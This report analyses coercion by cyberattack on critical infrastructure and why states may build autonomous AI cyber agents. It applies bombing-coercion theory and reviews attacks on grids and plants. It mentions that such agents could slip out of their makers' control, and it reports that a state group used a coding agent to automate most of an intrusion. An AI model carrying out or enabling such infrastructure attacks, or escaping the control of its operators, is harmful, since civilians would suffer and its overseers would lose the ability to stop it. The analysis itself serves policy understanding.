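# Coercion by cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and why states may build AI for it

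## What cyber coercion is and the claim made about AI

Cyber coercion is the use or threat of computer attacks to make another government change its behavior. The most serious form targets critical infrastructure, the systems a society needs to function, such as power, water, fuel, health care, finance and food supply. A state that could shut some of these down in a rival country might hope to win a concession by threatening to do so, or by causing a limited outage and threatening a larger one. Many scholars doubt that such threats work, but governments still worry about them, and they now also worry about AI systems that can plan and carry out a cyber operation with little or no human direction.

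Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, offer an account of why a state would want one. Both work at the Australian National University. Their name for the system is a Military AI Cyber Agent, or MAICA; a plainer one is autonomous cyber agent. Their paper, from June 2025, is mostly about loss of control, meaning an agent that its own makers can no longer stop. Coercion comes in as the motive for building it. States may pursue these agents, they write, because the threat of infrastructure-scale damage "offers a powerful coercive tool". They do not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

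1. A cyberattack can badly damage the infrastructure that modern life depends on, above all electricity, fuel and water.
2. The threat of that damage moves governments. Dubber and Lazar call civil disruption and the potential for mass civilian deaths "potent tools of strategic coercion".
3. States believe this. They are "already convinced", on Dubber and Lazar's account, that cyberspace can give a weaker country a way to deter a stronger one.
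4. AI puts the capability within reach. Specialised AI tools can already handle nearly every stage of an attack, and the main work left is to join them together.
5. So states will field autonomous cyber agents as soon as they can, even before they have fully tested them.

The conclusion is about what states will do, so it requires only that they believe such threats work. If they are wrong, they would still be building a dangerous weapon, even though it could not do the job they built it for. The argument may not require even that belief. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, point out that leaders often use coercive tools without much expectation of success, because they lack better options.

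The paper gives little support for its claim that the threat influences governments. Dubber and Lazar rest the point on a citation to *The Hacker and the State*, a 2020 book by the political scientist Ben Buchanan. But Buchanan's central argument points the other way. He holds that hacking is good for changing the state of play between rivals but poor for sending them signals, which include threats.

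In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reached a different conclusion from Dubber and Lazar's. Its researchers call the system a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. *When AI Runs the Operations*, their article in Just Security, defines a HACCA as an agent that can independently carry out operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The researchers expect such agents to make destructive attacks much more feasible but to change coercion little, chiefly because a state cannot reveal a secret foothold without risking its loss. Both groups think capable agents are coming and that states will have strong reasons to want them, but they disagree about whether a greater ability to destroy also makes a state better able to coerce.

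Events since June 2025 have mostly supported Dubber and Lazar's view of what AI can do. When they wrote, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent. They judged the last stage of an attack, where the agent must decide for itself how to achieve its goal inside the target, to be the weakest link. That November, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty targets. The group automated 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Just Security. The AI security firm Irregular has since tested whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish, adapting and recovering from failures along the way. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on these scenarios is 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

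Two later sections cover the premise about infrastructure, one on the damage that attacks can do and the other on defence and recovery. Four more cover the premise that threats change governments' decisions. They discuss how a threat changes a decision, why cyber threats are hard to believe, what these threats have achieved so far, and whether AI strengthens them. The sections on the cost and reach of attacks and on why states may build these systems cover what AI makes attainable, what states believe, and what they are likely to do as a result.

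### Coercion and brute force

Most of the vocabulary of coercion comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes two things that force can do. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the other side wants, as when a burglar empties a safe. Force can also hurt, which gains nothing directly. Apart from revenge, the only use of hurting is to influence what somebody does next.

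Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to make another actor choose differently. A kidnapper who demands a ransom needs the family to decide to pay. The family has to believe that the kidnapper can and would harm the hostage if they refused (credibility), and that paying will bring the hostage home (assurance). As Biddle notes in *Coercion Theory* (2020), a kidnapper who kills the hostage removes the family's reason to concede.

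Coercion and brute force are easy to confuse in cyberspace, because the same break-in can serve either purpose. Dubber and Lazar imagine a state that orders its AI agent to disrupt another country's election, and the agent destroys voter-registration data shortly before polling day. This is brute force, because nobody makes a demand and nobody in the target country has a choice to make. It would succeed even if the victims never learned who did it. Dubber and Lazar reasonably use the example to show that the technology is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that the same agent could extract a concession. Much military hacking is also brute force, since hacking that clears the way for a strike works whatever the target decides. Just Security describes cyber operations as an increasingly important supplement to physical attack, citing recent American operations in Iran and Venezuela.

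Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence aims to keep a target from acting, as when a householder puts up a sign advertising a burglar alarm. Compellence, a word Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, aims to make a target act, stop acting or undo something. His chapter includes an example close to the subject of this report, in which a landlord who wants a tenant out turns off the water and electricity instead of forcibly evicting the family. Unlike the alarm, which sounds only if someone breaks in, this pressure starts first and continues until the tenant leaves.

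Dubber and Lazar switch between the two forms of coercion without saying so. Their remarks about states' beliefs concern deterrence, as does their suggestion that an agent could retaliate automatically for a state that had lost its leaders. But "a powerful coercive tool" sounds like more than deterrence. Autonomous agents may well help a state deter others but do little to help it force concessions from them, so evidence for one use should not count as evidence for the other.

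A coercer can also use punishment or denial. Punishment means hurting the target, or threatening to, until holding out is worse than giving in, as when a state threatens to bomb a city unless its government surrenders. Denial means making the target's plan fail, or persuading the target that it will fail, so that the plan no longer seems worth trying. Biddle's example is NATO's ground exercises, which are meant to convince Russia that an attack would fail. Denial is similar to brute force, except that the opponent gives up. If an army stays at home because it expects to lose, denial has worked, but if it attacks and loses, it has been stopped by brute force.

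Real plans mix punishment, denial and brute force. In 2023 the US intelligence agencies judged that if Beijing thought war was imminent, it would almost certainly consider aggressive cyber operations against infrastructure in the American homeland and military assets worldwide. According to the agencies' assessment, quoted by Lonergan and Poznansky, the attacks would aim to deter American military action by impeding decision-making, "inducing societal panic, and interfering with the deployment of U.S. forces". Causing panic is punishment, and interfering with deployment works as denial if the prospect of it keeps Washington out of the war. If Washington fights anyway and its forces arrive late, the interference has worked as brute force, and China has gained something from an attack that failed to coerce anyone. This is one reason a state's interest in such attacks is weak evidence that it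 believes in coercion.

How researchers define coercion also affects how they count cases. *Coercion and Cyberspace*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, describes the concept as muddled because it lacks a clear operational definition. It notes that most writers rely on Schelling's definition or one by the political scientist Alexander George. A researcher who counts every hostile intrusion between rivals as attempted coercion will record many failures, including some operations in which the attacker made no demand.

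### What a cyber operation involves

An electricity or water company runs two kinds of computer systems. Its information technology, or IT, handles office work such as email, billing and customer records. Its operational technology, or OT, runs the physical process. NIST, the US standards agency, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, and notes that all critical infrastructures contain it. An attack on IT can stop a company from sending bills or reading its files. An attacker generally has to reach the OT to interfere directly with a pump or a circuit breaker.

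Either way, the attacker first needs access to the target's network, and can lose that access if a defender finds it. States that want to be able to do damage in a war therefore try to gain access in peacetime and keep it, a practice known as pre-positioning.

The example that American officials cite most is Volt Typhoon, their name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. In February 2024 US agencies and their allies announced that the group had broken into the IT systems of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the continental United States and in territories including Guam. In a joint advisory, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, they explained that the choice of targets did not fit spying. The US agencies judged with high confidence that the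 group wanted a position from which to cross into operational technology (OT) and disrupt it. The American cyber defence agency, CISA (2024), expected the group to use that position "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States". The agencies confirmed that the group had access to IT systems, but they inferred its plan to cross into OT.

A hidden foothold coerces nobody until the other side learns of it and infers a threat from it. Something like this may have happened at a secret meeting between Chinese and American officials in Geneva in December 2024. According to SecurityWeek, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story, the Chinese officials made "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" remarks that the Americans took as an admission. The Americans concluded that China had meant the intrusions to scare the United States out of involvement over Taiwan. If they were right, this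 was deterrence without a spoken threat. But the account is second-hand and comes from unnamed people, and its most important claim rests on how the American delegation interpreted Chinese hints.

Wiper malware, one of two tools that recur in later sections, is software that destroys the data on the machines it reaches, so the owner must rebuild them or restore them from backups. A coercer can't use machines it has already wiped as leverage, so any leverage comes from the threat to those still running.

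The other tool is the zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no chance to fix. This makes it valuable to an attacker but also easy to lose, since the maker can start on a repair as soon as somebody reports it. Finding such flaws has traditionally taken scarce human skill. Irregular also tests AI models on this task, using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges in the "Hard" tier, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the tier above, "Elite".

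## How a threat of damage changes a government's decision

Schelling called the ability to make others suffer "the power to hurt" and treated it as bargaining power. It works best when held in reserve, because conceding cannot undo past damage and a government gives in to avoid the damage it still expects. An actual attack helps the coercer mainly by making the next one easier to imagine. In the Mexican War, American guns bombarded Vera Cruz until it surrendered, and Schelling notes that when American troops later held Mexico City, they did not have to say what they could do to it.

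A bargain also requires that the target would lose less by giving in than by suffering the damage, and that the coercer wants the concession more than it wants to hurt the target. Two enemies who care only about ruining each other cannot bargain. The coercer needs to find out what the target values, and the target needs to know which actions will bring on the damage and which will stop it.

The effect of a threat also depends on who makes the decision. When German bombers attacked London in 1940, a frightened Londoner might well have stayed away from work. Schelling writes that to Churchill's government the same bombs were a cause of inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to change its policy. Similarly, an attack on a water company hurts the company's customers first, and it coerces the government only if the government cares enough about them.

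For most of history, an army had to beat the opposing army before it could do much harm to the people behind it. Bombers partly removed that obstacle, and nuclear weapons removed it altogether. A state can also use a cyberattack to reach a power station without defeating an army, which is a large part of the appeal. But the attack must do enough damage once it gets there. Germany's V-2 rocket reached London but lacked, in Schelling's words, "a punitive payload worth carrying". The next section considers whether a cyberattack can do enough damage.

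### Pape's study of bombing

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape tested these ideas against the record of air power, asking why some governments give way under bombing and others do not. He uses "coercion" for what Schelling called compellence, so his results apply to forcing a government to change course and have little bearing on deterrence. Deterrence may be easier. Pape cites a count in which 24% of compellent threats succeeded, against 63% of deterrent ones, though he warns that the two samples are not comparable.

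He sums up the target's decision in an equation:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of resisting to the target government. B is what the government hopes to keep or gain by resisting, usually territory, and p(B) is its chance of succeeding. C is what it could lose by resisting, and p(C) is the chance of that loss. The government concedes when R falls below zero.

Pape thinks a coercer can seldom change B, because a nation's attachment to territory changes slowly or not at all. Punishment raises C by hurting civilians or the economy they depend on. A risk strategy, which Pape associates mostly with Schelling, raises p(C) by increasing the damage step by step, perhaps with pauses for negotiation, so that the target comes to expect much worse. Denial lowers p(B) by wrecking the military plan the target hoped would get it what it wanted.

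To see which of these succeeds, Pape collected all 33 strategic air campaigns from 1917 to 1991 and split those in which the target's situation changed partway through, which gave him 40 cases. He included a campaign only if the coercer demanded something important, the target could still fight back, and the threat was clear. He then rated each target's civilian and military vulnerability. Civilian vulnerability was high if at least 1% of the population might die despite the best countermeasures. Military vulnerability was high if the target could not be sure of taking or holding the territory even with extra effort. He counted coercion as successful if the target met the coercer's demands before final defeat.

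Coercers succeeded in 16 of the 40 cases, distributed like this:

| | High military vulnerability | Low or medium military vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **High civilian vulnerability** | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| **Low or medium civilian vulnerability** | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 |

Coercion succeeded far more often when the target's military vulnerability was high (82% of cases) than when it was not (9%). The gap was smaller for civilian vulnerability, with success in 50% of cases where it was high and 33% where it was not, and that gap came from four cases involving nuclear weapons. Without those cases, coercers succeeded a third of the time whether or not civilians were highly vulnerable. They never succeeded in the 21 conventional cases where military vulnerability was not high.

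American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 did not stop the North's war in the South, but similar bombing in 1972 helped to produce a ceasefire. Pape points out in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) that the later campaign killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. The difference was that the North had moved from guerrilla war to a large conventional invasion, which needed supplies and massed troops that aircraft could hit. Even then, Washington got a ceasefire but not a withdrawal of Northern troops, because it had stopped their advance but could not dislodge them.

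Pape gives several reasons why punishment fails, and most of them apply to a country without electricity as much as to one under bombardment. A government that enters a serious dispute has already decided that the stakes justify some suffering. Conventional weapons also do less harm than their users expect. The bombing of Japan, which Pape calls the most devastating campaign ever directed at civilians, killed about 900,000 people out of a population of 70 million. The target country also adapts by moving people out of danger, rationing scarce goods and finding substitutes, so its economy declines gradually rather than collapsing suddenly.

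Nor do the victims turn on their rulers in a way that helps the attacker. After the Second World War, American interviewers found that 62% of people in unbombed German towns had trusted their national leaders, compared with 48% in heavily bombed ones. The difference is real, but it did not lead to a revolution. People who have lost their homes mostly look after themselves, and an angry crowd can do little while the army stays loyal. Pape complains that American planners keep forgetting this. He writes that advocates of bombing Iraq's power plants got their way in August 1990 partly because nobody remembered that such attacks had failed in Korea and Vietnam.

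Denial works better because a government that believes it cannot win sees no point in enduring losses it would have accepted in order to win. But Pape thinks that a coercer who succeeds has usually saved little time or expense compared with winning the war outright.

### How far to trust the numbers

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, counted 53 attempts at air coercion from 1917 to 1999, of which 19 (36%) succeeded, according to figures quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). That is close to Pape's overall rate of 40%. Critics mostly dispute how Pape sorted his cases and what he took them to prove.

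Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, criticize Pape's definition of success. They point out that he has to count the 1945 bombing of Germany as a failure because Allied armies still had to fight their way to Berlin, even though the bombing made that fight much easier. Pape's definition seems right for a study of coercion, but the cases he counts as failures don't prove that bombing in those cases was useless.

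Pape's categories are also less distinct than they look in the table, especially for infrastructure. Venable and Lukasik write that when American planners targeted Iraq's electricity in 1991, they mainly wanted to disable air defences and communications, but did not mind the effect on civilians. The attacks could therefore count as denial or punishment. Pape tries to settle such cases by asking how the planners expected the damage to change the enemy's behavior, but this helps only where they expected it to work in one way.

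A more awkward problem is that Pape's measure of military vulnerability comes close to assuming the result. He rates vulnerability by whether leaders could expect to take or hold the territory, and leaders who expect to lose it anyway have an obvious reason to give it up. *Air Power Meets Clausewitz* rejects the distinction between coercion and war, arguing that military coercion is essentially war. Pape admits that denial and fighting to win overlap. His finding about punishment is more reliable, because he could judge how many civilians were in danger without asking whether their government expected to win.

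In 1999, after the book came out, NATO bombed Serbia to make its leader, Slobodan Milosevic, stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. Attacks on his forces achieved little. Venable and Lukasik note that he moved towards a settlement only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia, and that Serbs believed NATO was hitting civilian targets on purpose. Pape argues instead that Milosevic feared an invasion because NATO had put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. But he allows that Kosovo is the one case in a century in which punishing civilians may have had a coercive effect. Milosevic was also under diplomatic and economic pressure, so the case by itself is not strong evidence either way.

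Pape deliberately left out minor demands, because a target might meet them under hardly any pressure. One of his examples is the British bombing of tribesmen in Aden in 1934, over a fine of five hundred dollars and the surrender of some criminals. We therefore can't learn much from his 24 failures about whether a modest threat can win a modest concession, and this may be the most important limit in applying his work to cyber coercion.

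### A simple model of compliance

A short calculation shows how the size of the demand matters. It is only an illustration, and the figures in it are invented. Suppose that:

- **V** is what the target gives up by complying.
- **D** is the damage an attack would do.
- **p** is the chance of an attack if the target refuses.
- **q** is the chance of an attack even if it complies.

Refusing costs the target p × D on average. Complying costs V, plus q × D because the attack may come anyway. So the target complies when

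(p − q) × D > V

The chance p equals s × w, where s is the chance that the attack would work and w is the chance that the coercer would launch it. Likewise, q is the chance of a successful attack after compliance. Both s and w are the target's estimates, so even an excellent weapon gives the coercer no leverage if the target thinks it is a bluff.

Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage. The target thinks the attack has an even chance of working (s = 0.5) and that the coercer is slightly more likely than not to carry it out (w = 0.6), so p is 0.3. If q is 0.1, the difference is 0.2, and the threat can secure only concessions worth less than $2 billion to the target.

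This is much less than the damage, and also less than the $3 billion that the target expects to lose, on average, by refusing. Suppose the coercer demands something worth $2.5 billion. Complying would cost the target $3.5 billion, the $2.5 billion demanded plus $1 billion for the remaining risk of attack, so it does better to refuse.

The threat loses its value as q, the probability of an attack if the target complies, rises towards p, the probability if it refuses. At q = 0.2, the threat can extract concessions worth up to $1 billion. At q = 0.3, the target is in equal danger whether it complies or refuses, so the threat gives it no reason to concede, however large the damage D. If q rises further, perhaps because the coercer takes a concession as a sign of weakness, complying puts the target in more danger than refusing.

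Pape's equation has no separate term for q, although he does say that no state will accept surrender terms that include heavy further punishment. His equation does include p(B), the probability that a target will keep what is at stake if it refuses. This model leaves out p(B) and assumes that a target that refuses will keep it. If the target has an even chance of losing it anyway, refusal protects only half its value on average, and the same $10 billion threat could win a concession worth up to $4 billion. So punishment might add to the effect of denial even if it seldom works alone. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman made a similar point after Kosovo. According to Venable and Lukasik, they thought Pape underestimated how much strategic bombing reinforces other kinds of pressure.

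A coercer can also lower V by offering something in return. An essay from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, argues that rewarding compliance has the same effect as making resistance more painful. Pape doubts that rewards work, because he thinks any bribe will look trivial beside territory that a state is willing to fight for. He is probably right about territory, but a reward may help when the coercer demands only a trade concession or the release of a prisoner.

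The model assumes that a government only compares expected losses. Real governments and their voters also get angry. Pape found that heavy bombing tended to make people apathetic, whereas light bombing made them furious and eager for reprisals. A limited outage meant as a warning could likewise provoke calls for retaliation. Lonergan and Poznansky expect Chinese attacks on American infrastructure to be as likely to rally the public as to divide it.

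Complying with a threat can harm a state's reputation, on top of whatever the state concedes. A state that has been deterred can say it never meant to act, but one that gives in to a compellent threat is visibly giving in, or "conspicuously compliant" in Schelling's words. Others may then threaten it too. The coercer may also demand more, and Schelling observed that it is hard to prove in advance that one demand will not lead to another. Real Instituto Elcano's analysis adds that great powers find this especially hard to prove, because a weaker state sees how easily they could make further demands.

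The same analysis uses prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size and often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Conceding and suffering a blackout are both losses, but the concession is certain, while the blackout may never come. Decision-makers may therefore resist even when resisting does much more harm than complying.

Domestic politics also mostly discourages concessions. Leaders who have told the public that an issue is vital find it hard to back down, and in wartime even a willingness to negotiate can look like treason. Governments can often choose who suffers, too. Nazi Germany dealt with shortages partly by starving people in Poland and the occupied Soviet territories, who had no say in its policy.

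All this suggests that $2 billion is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The actual figure could be higher, because a government might panic or fear an outage far more than the repair bill would justify.

### From bombing to cyberattack

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) examines how coercion theory applies to computer attacks. Erica Borghard, now Erica Lonergan, and Michael Poznansky later listed general conditions for successful coercion. The coercer must state clearly what it wants and what will happen otherwise, the threat must be credible, the threatened harm must outweigh whatever the target gains by defiance, and the coercer must provide assurance. Lonergan and Poznansky think assurance may be the hardest condition to meet. The model covers all of these conditions except communication. In the model, the target knows who is making the threat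 and what they want, which is often untrue in cyberspace.

Punishment is the most obvious of Pape's strategies for a cyberattack to serve, since the easiest targets are civilian. Sutherland, in *Applying Robert A. Pape’s Denial Strategy to Computer Warfare* (2016), argues that attacks on electricity, fuel or traffic control hurt civilians far more than soldiers, because armed forces have backup supplies and get priority when supplies are scarce. Wilde, in a Carnegie Endowment paper, sees the same logic in Russia's long cyber campaign against Ukraine, which targeted civilian infrastructure to wear down popular and political will. But punishment has the worst record of Pape's strategies, and cyberattacks would have to make it work better than bombing did.

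Pape thinks a risk strategy, in which an attacker might black out one district and then threaten the whole city, is weaker than outright punishment. Gradual campaigns give the target time to adapt, and the target tends to conclude that the coercer is holding back because it has to. The strategy is weaker still if the attacker cannot reliably take the next step. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalating a conflict, which would leave an attacker using a risk strategy with little further damage to threaten.

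Pape also finds that decapitation, meaning attacks on an enemy's leaders and their communications, rarely wins concessions on its own. A cyberattack might well cut a government off from its forces, but it is not obvious that disabling the people who would have to order a concession helps to win one.

The remaining strategy, denial, has the best record but is hard to achieve by cyberattack. An attacker has to find something that the enemy's plan cannot do without and that the enemy cannot replace. Destroying things of military value is not enough. American bombers destroyed much of North Vietnam's stored fuel between 1965 and 1968 with hardly any effect on the war, because the North's strategy did not depend on it. Sutherland thinks a state might achieve denial by concentrating on a few plants that make essential military goods, as part of a larger campaign.

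Pape noticed, before anyone applied his work to computers, that a military plan that depends on surprise has no coercive value, because the coercer cannot threaten the target with it without giving it away. An attack on the ports and railways that an army needs may be most effective when nobody expects it. In that case the attacker has good reason to carry it out without warning, which is brute force rather than coercion.

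## How much damage a cyberattack on infrastructure can do

A threat can coerce a target only if the target believes the threatened damage is possible. Dubber and Lazar call the risk from autonomous cyber agents catastrophic, and a footnote places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the catastrophic scale. No cyberattack has come close to doing that much harm. The costliest have caused tens of billions of dollars in damage, and the two that blacked out parts of Ukraine did so for six hours or less.

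An attacker can try to destroy data across many organisations, shut down a whole sector of the economy, temporarily interrupt a physical process, or permanently wreck equipment. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, but the harder attacks do not necessarily do more harm. NotPetya, which destroyed data, did more financial damage than any other attack described below.

### Destroying data

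In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that destroyed data and copied itself from one machine to the next. It targeted Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, puts the damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk, which has about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, came to a standstill for a week. NotPetya also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

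An attack like this has to reach many machines before anyone stops it. NotPetya did so partly by exploiting flaws that let it run on a computer without the user doing anything. Such flaws are rare in widely used software, and becoming rarer as software makers repair them faster. Without one, the attacker has to break into organisations separately and prepare to wipe all their machines at once, which takes much longer.

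Recovery depends mostly on backups. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes how hackers disabled the computers of Ukraine's election commission four days before the May 2014 presidential election. The commission restored them from backups within about twenty hours, and the election went ahead.

Defenders can also catch a wiper while it is running. On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to wipe the computers of a Polish power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The plant's security software detected the wiper altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team. A modified version failed later that day, but the attackers overwrote parts of some server disks by other means. They had probably been preparing for a long time. The team found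 traces of an intruder from as early as March, but could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible.

A wiper that spreads by itself can also make coercion harder. If the attackers cannot control where it goes, they cannot convincingly promise to spare a country that complies, or even their own.

### Bringing down a sector

A more ambitious attacker would identify the companies that a sector depends on and disable them at the same time. In banking, the attacker might alter records as well as delete them, because a bank can't reopen until it knows which balances are correct, even if its computers are working again. In health care, such an attack could kill people. The attacker would have to understand how the companies depend on one another, break into dozens of them, and stay hidden in all of them until the day of the attack.

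Nobody has carried out this kind of attack, so any estimate of the recovery time is a guess. Rebuilding the computers might take days or weeks, and working out which records to trust could take much longer.

The more victims an attack has, the more likely one of them is to notice the intrusion and warn the rest. Sectors also share suppliers and networks, which makes the damage larger but harder to confine. An attack on American finance, for example, would probably hurt the attacker's own banks.

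The Polish attack comes closest to a real case, because it struck many sites in one sector on the same day. Besides the large plant, the attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a smaller heat and power plant, and an unconnected manufacturing company, all during cold, snowy weather. At the farms, they disabled the equipment grid operators use to monitor and control each site, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but its report concludes that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

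CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson and found no attempt to extort a ransom. It attributes them to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

### Interrupting a physical process

Before attackers can stop a physical process, they have to reach the operational technology (OT) that controls it and learn how the equipment works. The attack on three Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015 shows how slow this can be. Maschmeyer traces it to emails that Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, sent to the companies' staff in May 2014. The hackers needed about five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to use them.

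On 23 December the attackers disconnected about 30 substations, cutting power to about 230,000 people, and flooded the companies' phone lines with calls. Ninety minutes later they began deleting data on the companies' computers to hinder the repair. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

The hackers spent nineteen months on an attack that cut power to less than 1% of Ukraine's population and interrupted about 0.015% of a day's electricity consumption. Only a few Ukrainian news outlets covered the outage, none on the front page. The hackers were also lucky to get that far, because all three companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it.

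Sandworm tried again in December 2016, after 31 months of preparation. Maschmeyer rates this operation's aims as more severe than the first's, but it achieved only part of the intended effect, and the outage lasted 75 minutes.

At the smaller Polish plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. They also locked the controllers with passwords. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity. The plant's managers at first blamed a mistake by engineers doing maintenance, and an attack puts no pressure on people who think it was an accident.

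A wider attack could take longer to repair. Technicians can restore many office computers at once from automatic backups, but they often have to reprogram industrial controllers one at a time with specialised equipment. They may also need new hardware. After the 2022 hack of the satellite company Viasat, customers had to wait for tens of thousands of replacement modems. Manual control requires equipment that people can still operate by hand and staff who know how to do it. The Ukrainian companies' Soviet-era equipment made this easy, but a more automated grid might not recover so quickly.

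*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a leading cyber power attacks an American electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers. Tens of thousands of them lose power for several hours to several days, which also affects hospitals, telephone networks and factories. The outage would last longer than the one in Ukraine in 2015 but affect fewer people.

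### Destroying equipment

The best-known case of physical destruction is Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about 1,000 of the several thousand centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. This delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. Stuxnet took five years to develop, and its makers reportedly bought sample equipment to destroy in tests. An antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident.

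The attackers behind Triton, malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, got into the plant's safety controllers, the computers that shut it down when conditions become dangerous. They apparently hoped to cause an explosion, but they triggered two shutdowns by mistake, and the investigation that followed exposed them.

Attacks like these are rare mainly because software does not control everything in a plant. If the pressure in a vessel rises too far, a relief valve opens mechanically, whatever the computers are doing. When engineers review the design of a chemical plant, good practice is to check that each possible disaster would be prevented by some device that has no computer in it. Where they have done this properly, it may be physically impossible for even an excellent hacker to blow the plant up.

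The attacker also needs to know how the machinery behaves under abnormal conditions, which requires engineers as well as programmers. The attacker usually has to test the attack on real equipment and may get only one chance to use it. A state that only wants to wreck a power station can often do so more reliably with missiles or drones.

Mechanical safeguards offer less protection to things that cannot safely stop. A cargo ship that loses power keeps moving, and in 2024 one destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. Replacing the bridge will cost $4 billion to $5 billion. This was an accident, but it shows how much damage a fairly simple failure could cause.

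Damage to equipment also takes the longest to repair, because somebody has to build and install a replacement. Large grid transformers are a particular worry because they are scarce and utilities may wait years for a new one. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a scenario in which disrupting nine transformers causes widespread outages.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer thinks that cyber operations so often disappoint because hackers, like spies, work secretly inside a system that belongs to someone else. A bomber can still hit its target after the enemy has seen it coming. But a victim who discovers a hacker can remove the malware and repair the flaw that let it in. The effort of staying hidden forces hackers to compromise between three things:

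- **Speed** is how quickly an operation goes from its start to its effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- **Control** is the hackers' hold over the system and over what the attack does.

Maschmeyer calls the tradeoff between speed, intensity and control the subversive trilemma, because improving one tends to make the other two worse. Hackers who work quickly have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Doing more harm requires deeper or wider access, which takes longer to get and is easier to discover. Avoiding side effects also takes more time, and usually means attacking fewer targets. Stuxnet combined intensity with a good deal of control, but it took five years of work.

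He tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine:

| Operation | Time taken | Intensity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Serious effect on one target | Backups restored service within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Serious effects on many people | Power returned within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | The most serious effect sought | Partial success, over in 75 minutes |
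| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | The largest number of targets | Lasting data loss, with damage far outside Ukraine |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Minor effects on few targets | Worked as planned and did not spread out of control |

Maschmeyer judges that only NotPetya measurably changed the balance of power between Russia and Ukraine. He chose Ukraine because conditions there strongly favoured the attackers, who spoke the language and could exploit Russian spies' penetration of Ukrainian institutions and the Russian technology used at many industrial sites. If the trilemma held attackers back even in Ukraine, it should hold them back elsewhere.

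Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer underrates cyber operations because he ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer's evidence is thin, with only five operations by Russia against one neighbour, and he had to infer Russia's goals. His theory is also hard to disprove, because he can attribute almost any failure to a lack of speed, intensity or control. For example, the hackers took a year longer over the 2016 attack than the 2015 one and achieved less, but he can attribute this to their greater ambition.

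Still, the basic trade-off is plausible. In his reply to Healey, Maschmeyer (2022) writes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. This matters for coercion because governments usually make their most serious threats in a crisis, when the goal is both important and urgent. A state that waits until then to look for a way into a rival's power grid will probably be too late.

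Pre-positioning avoids the delay, but the attacker then has to keep its access for years, and in that time the target may discover the intrusion or happen to replace the equipment. AI agents might help by doing the preparatory work faster and in more places at once.

### The worst cases on paper

Worst-case forecasts describe far more damage than any cyberattack on infrastructure has caused. The most famous is a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In it, hackers damage 50 generators on the grid that serves roughly the eastern half of the United States, cutting power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. Ports shut down, water supplies fail as electric pumps stop, and more people die as health and safety systems break down.

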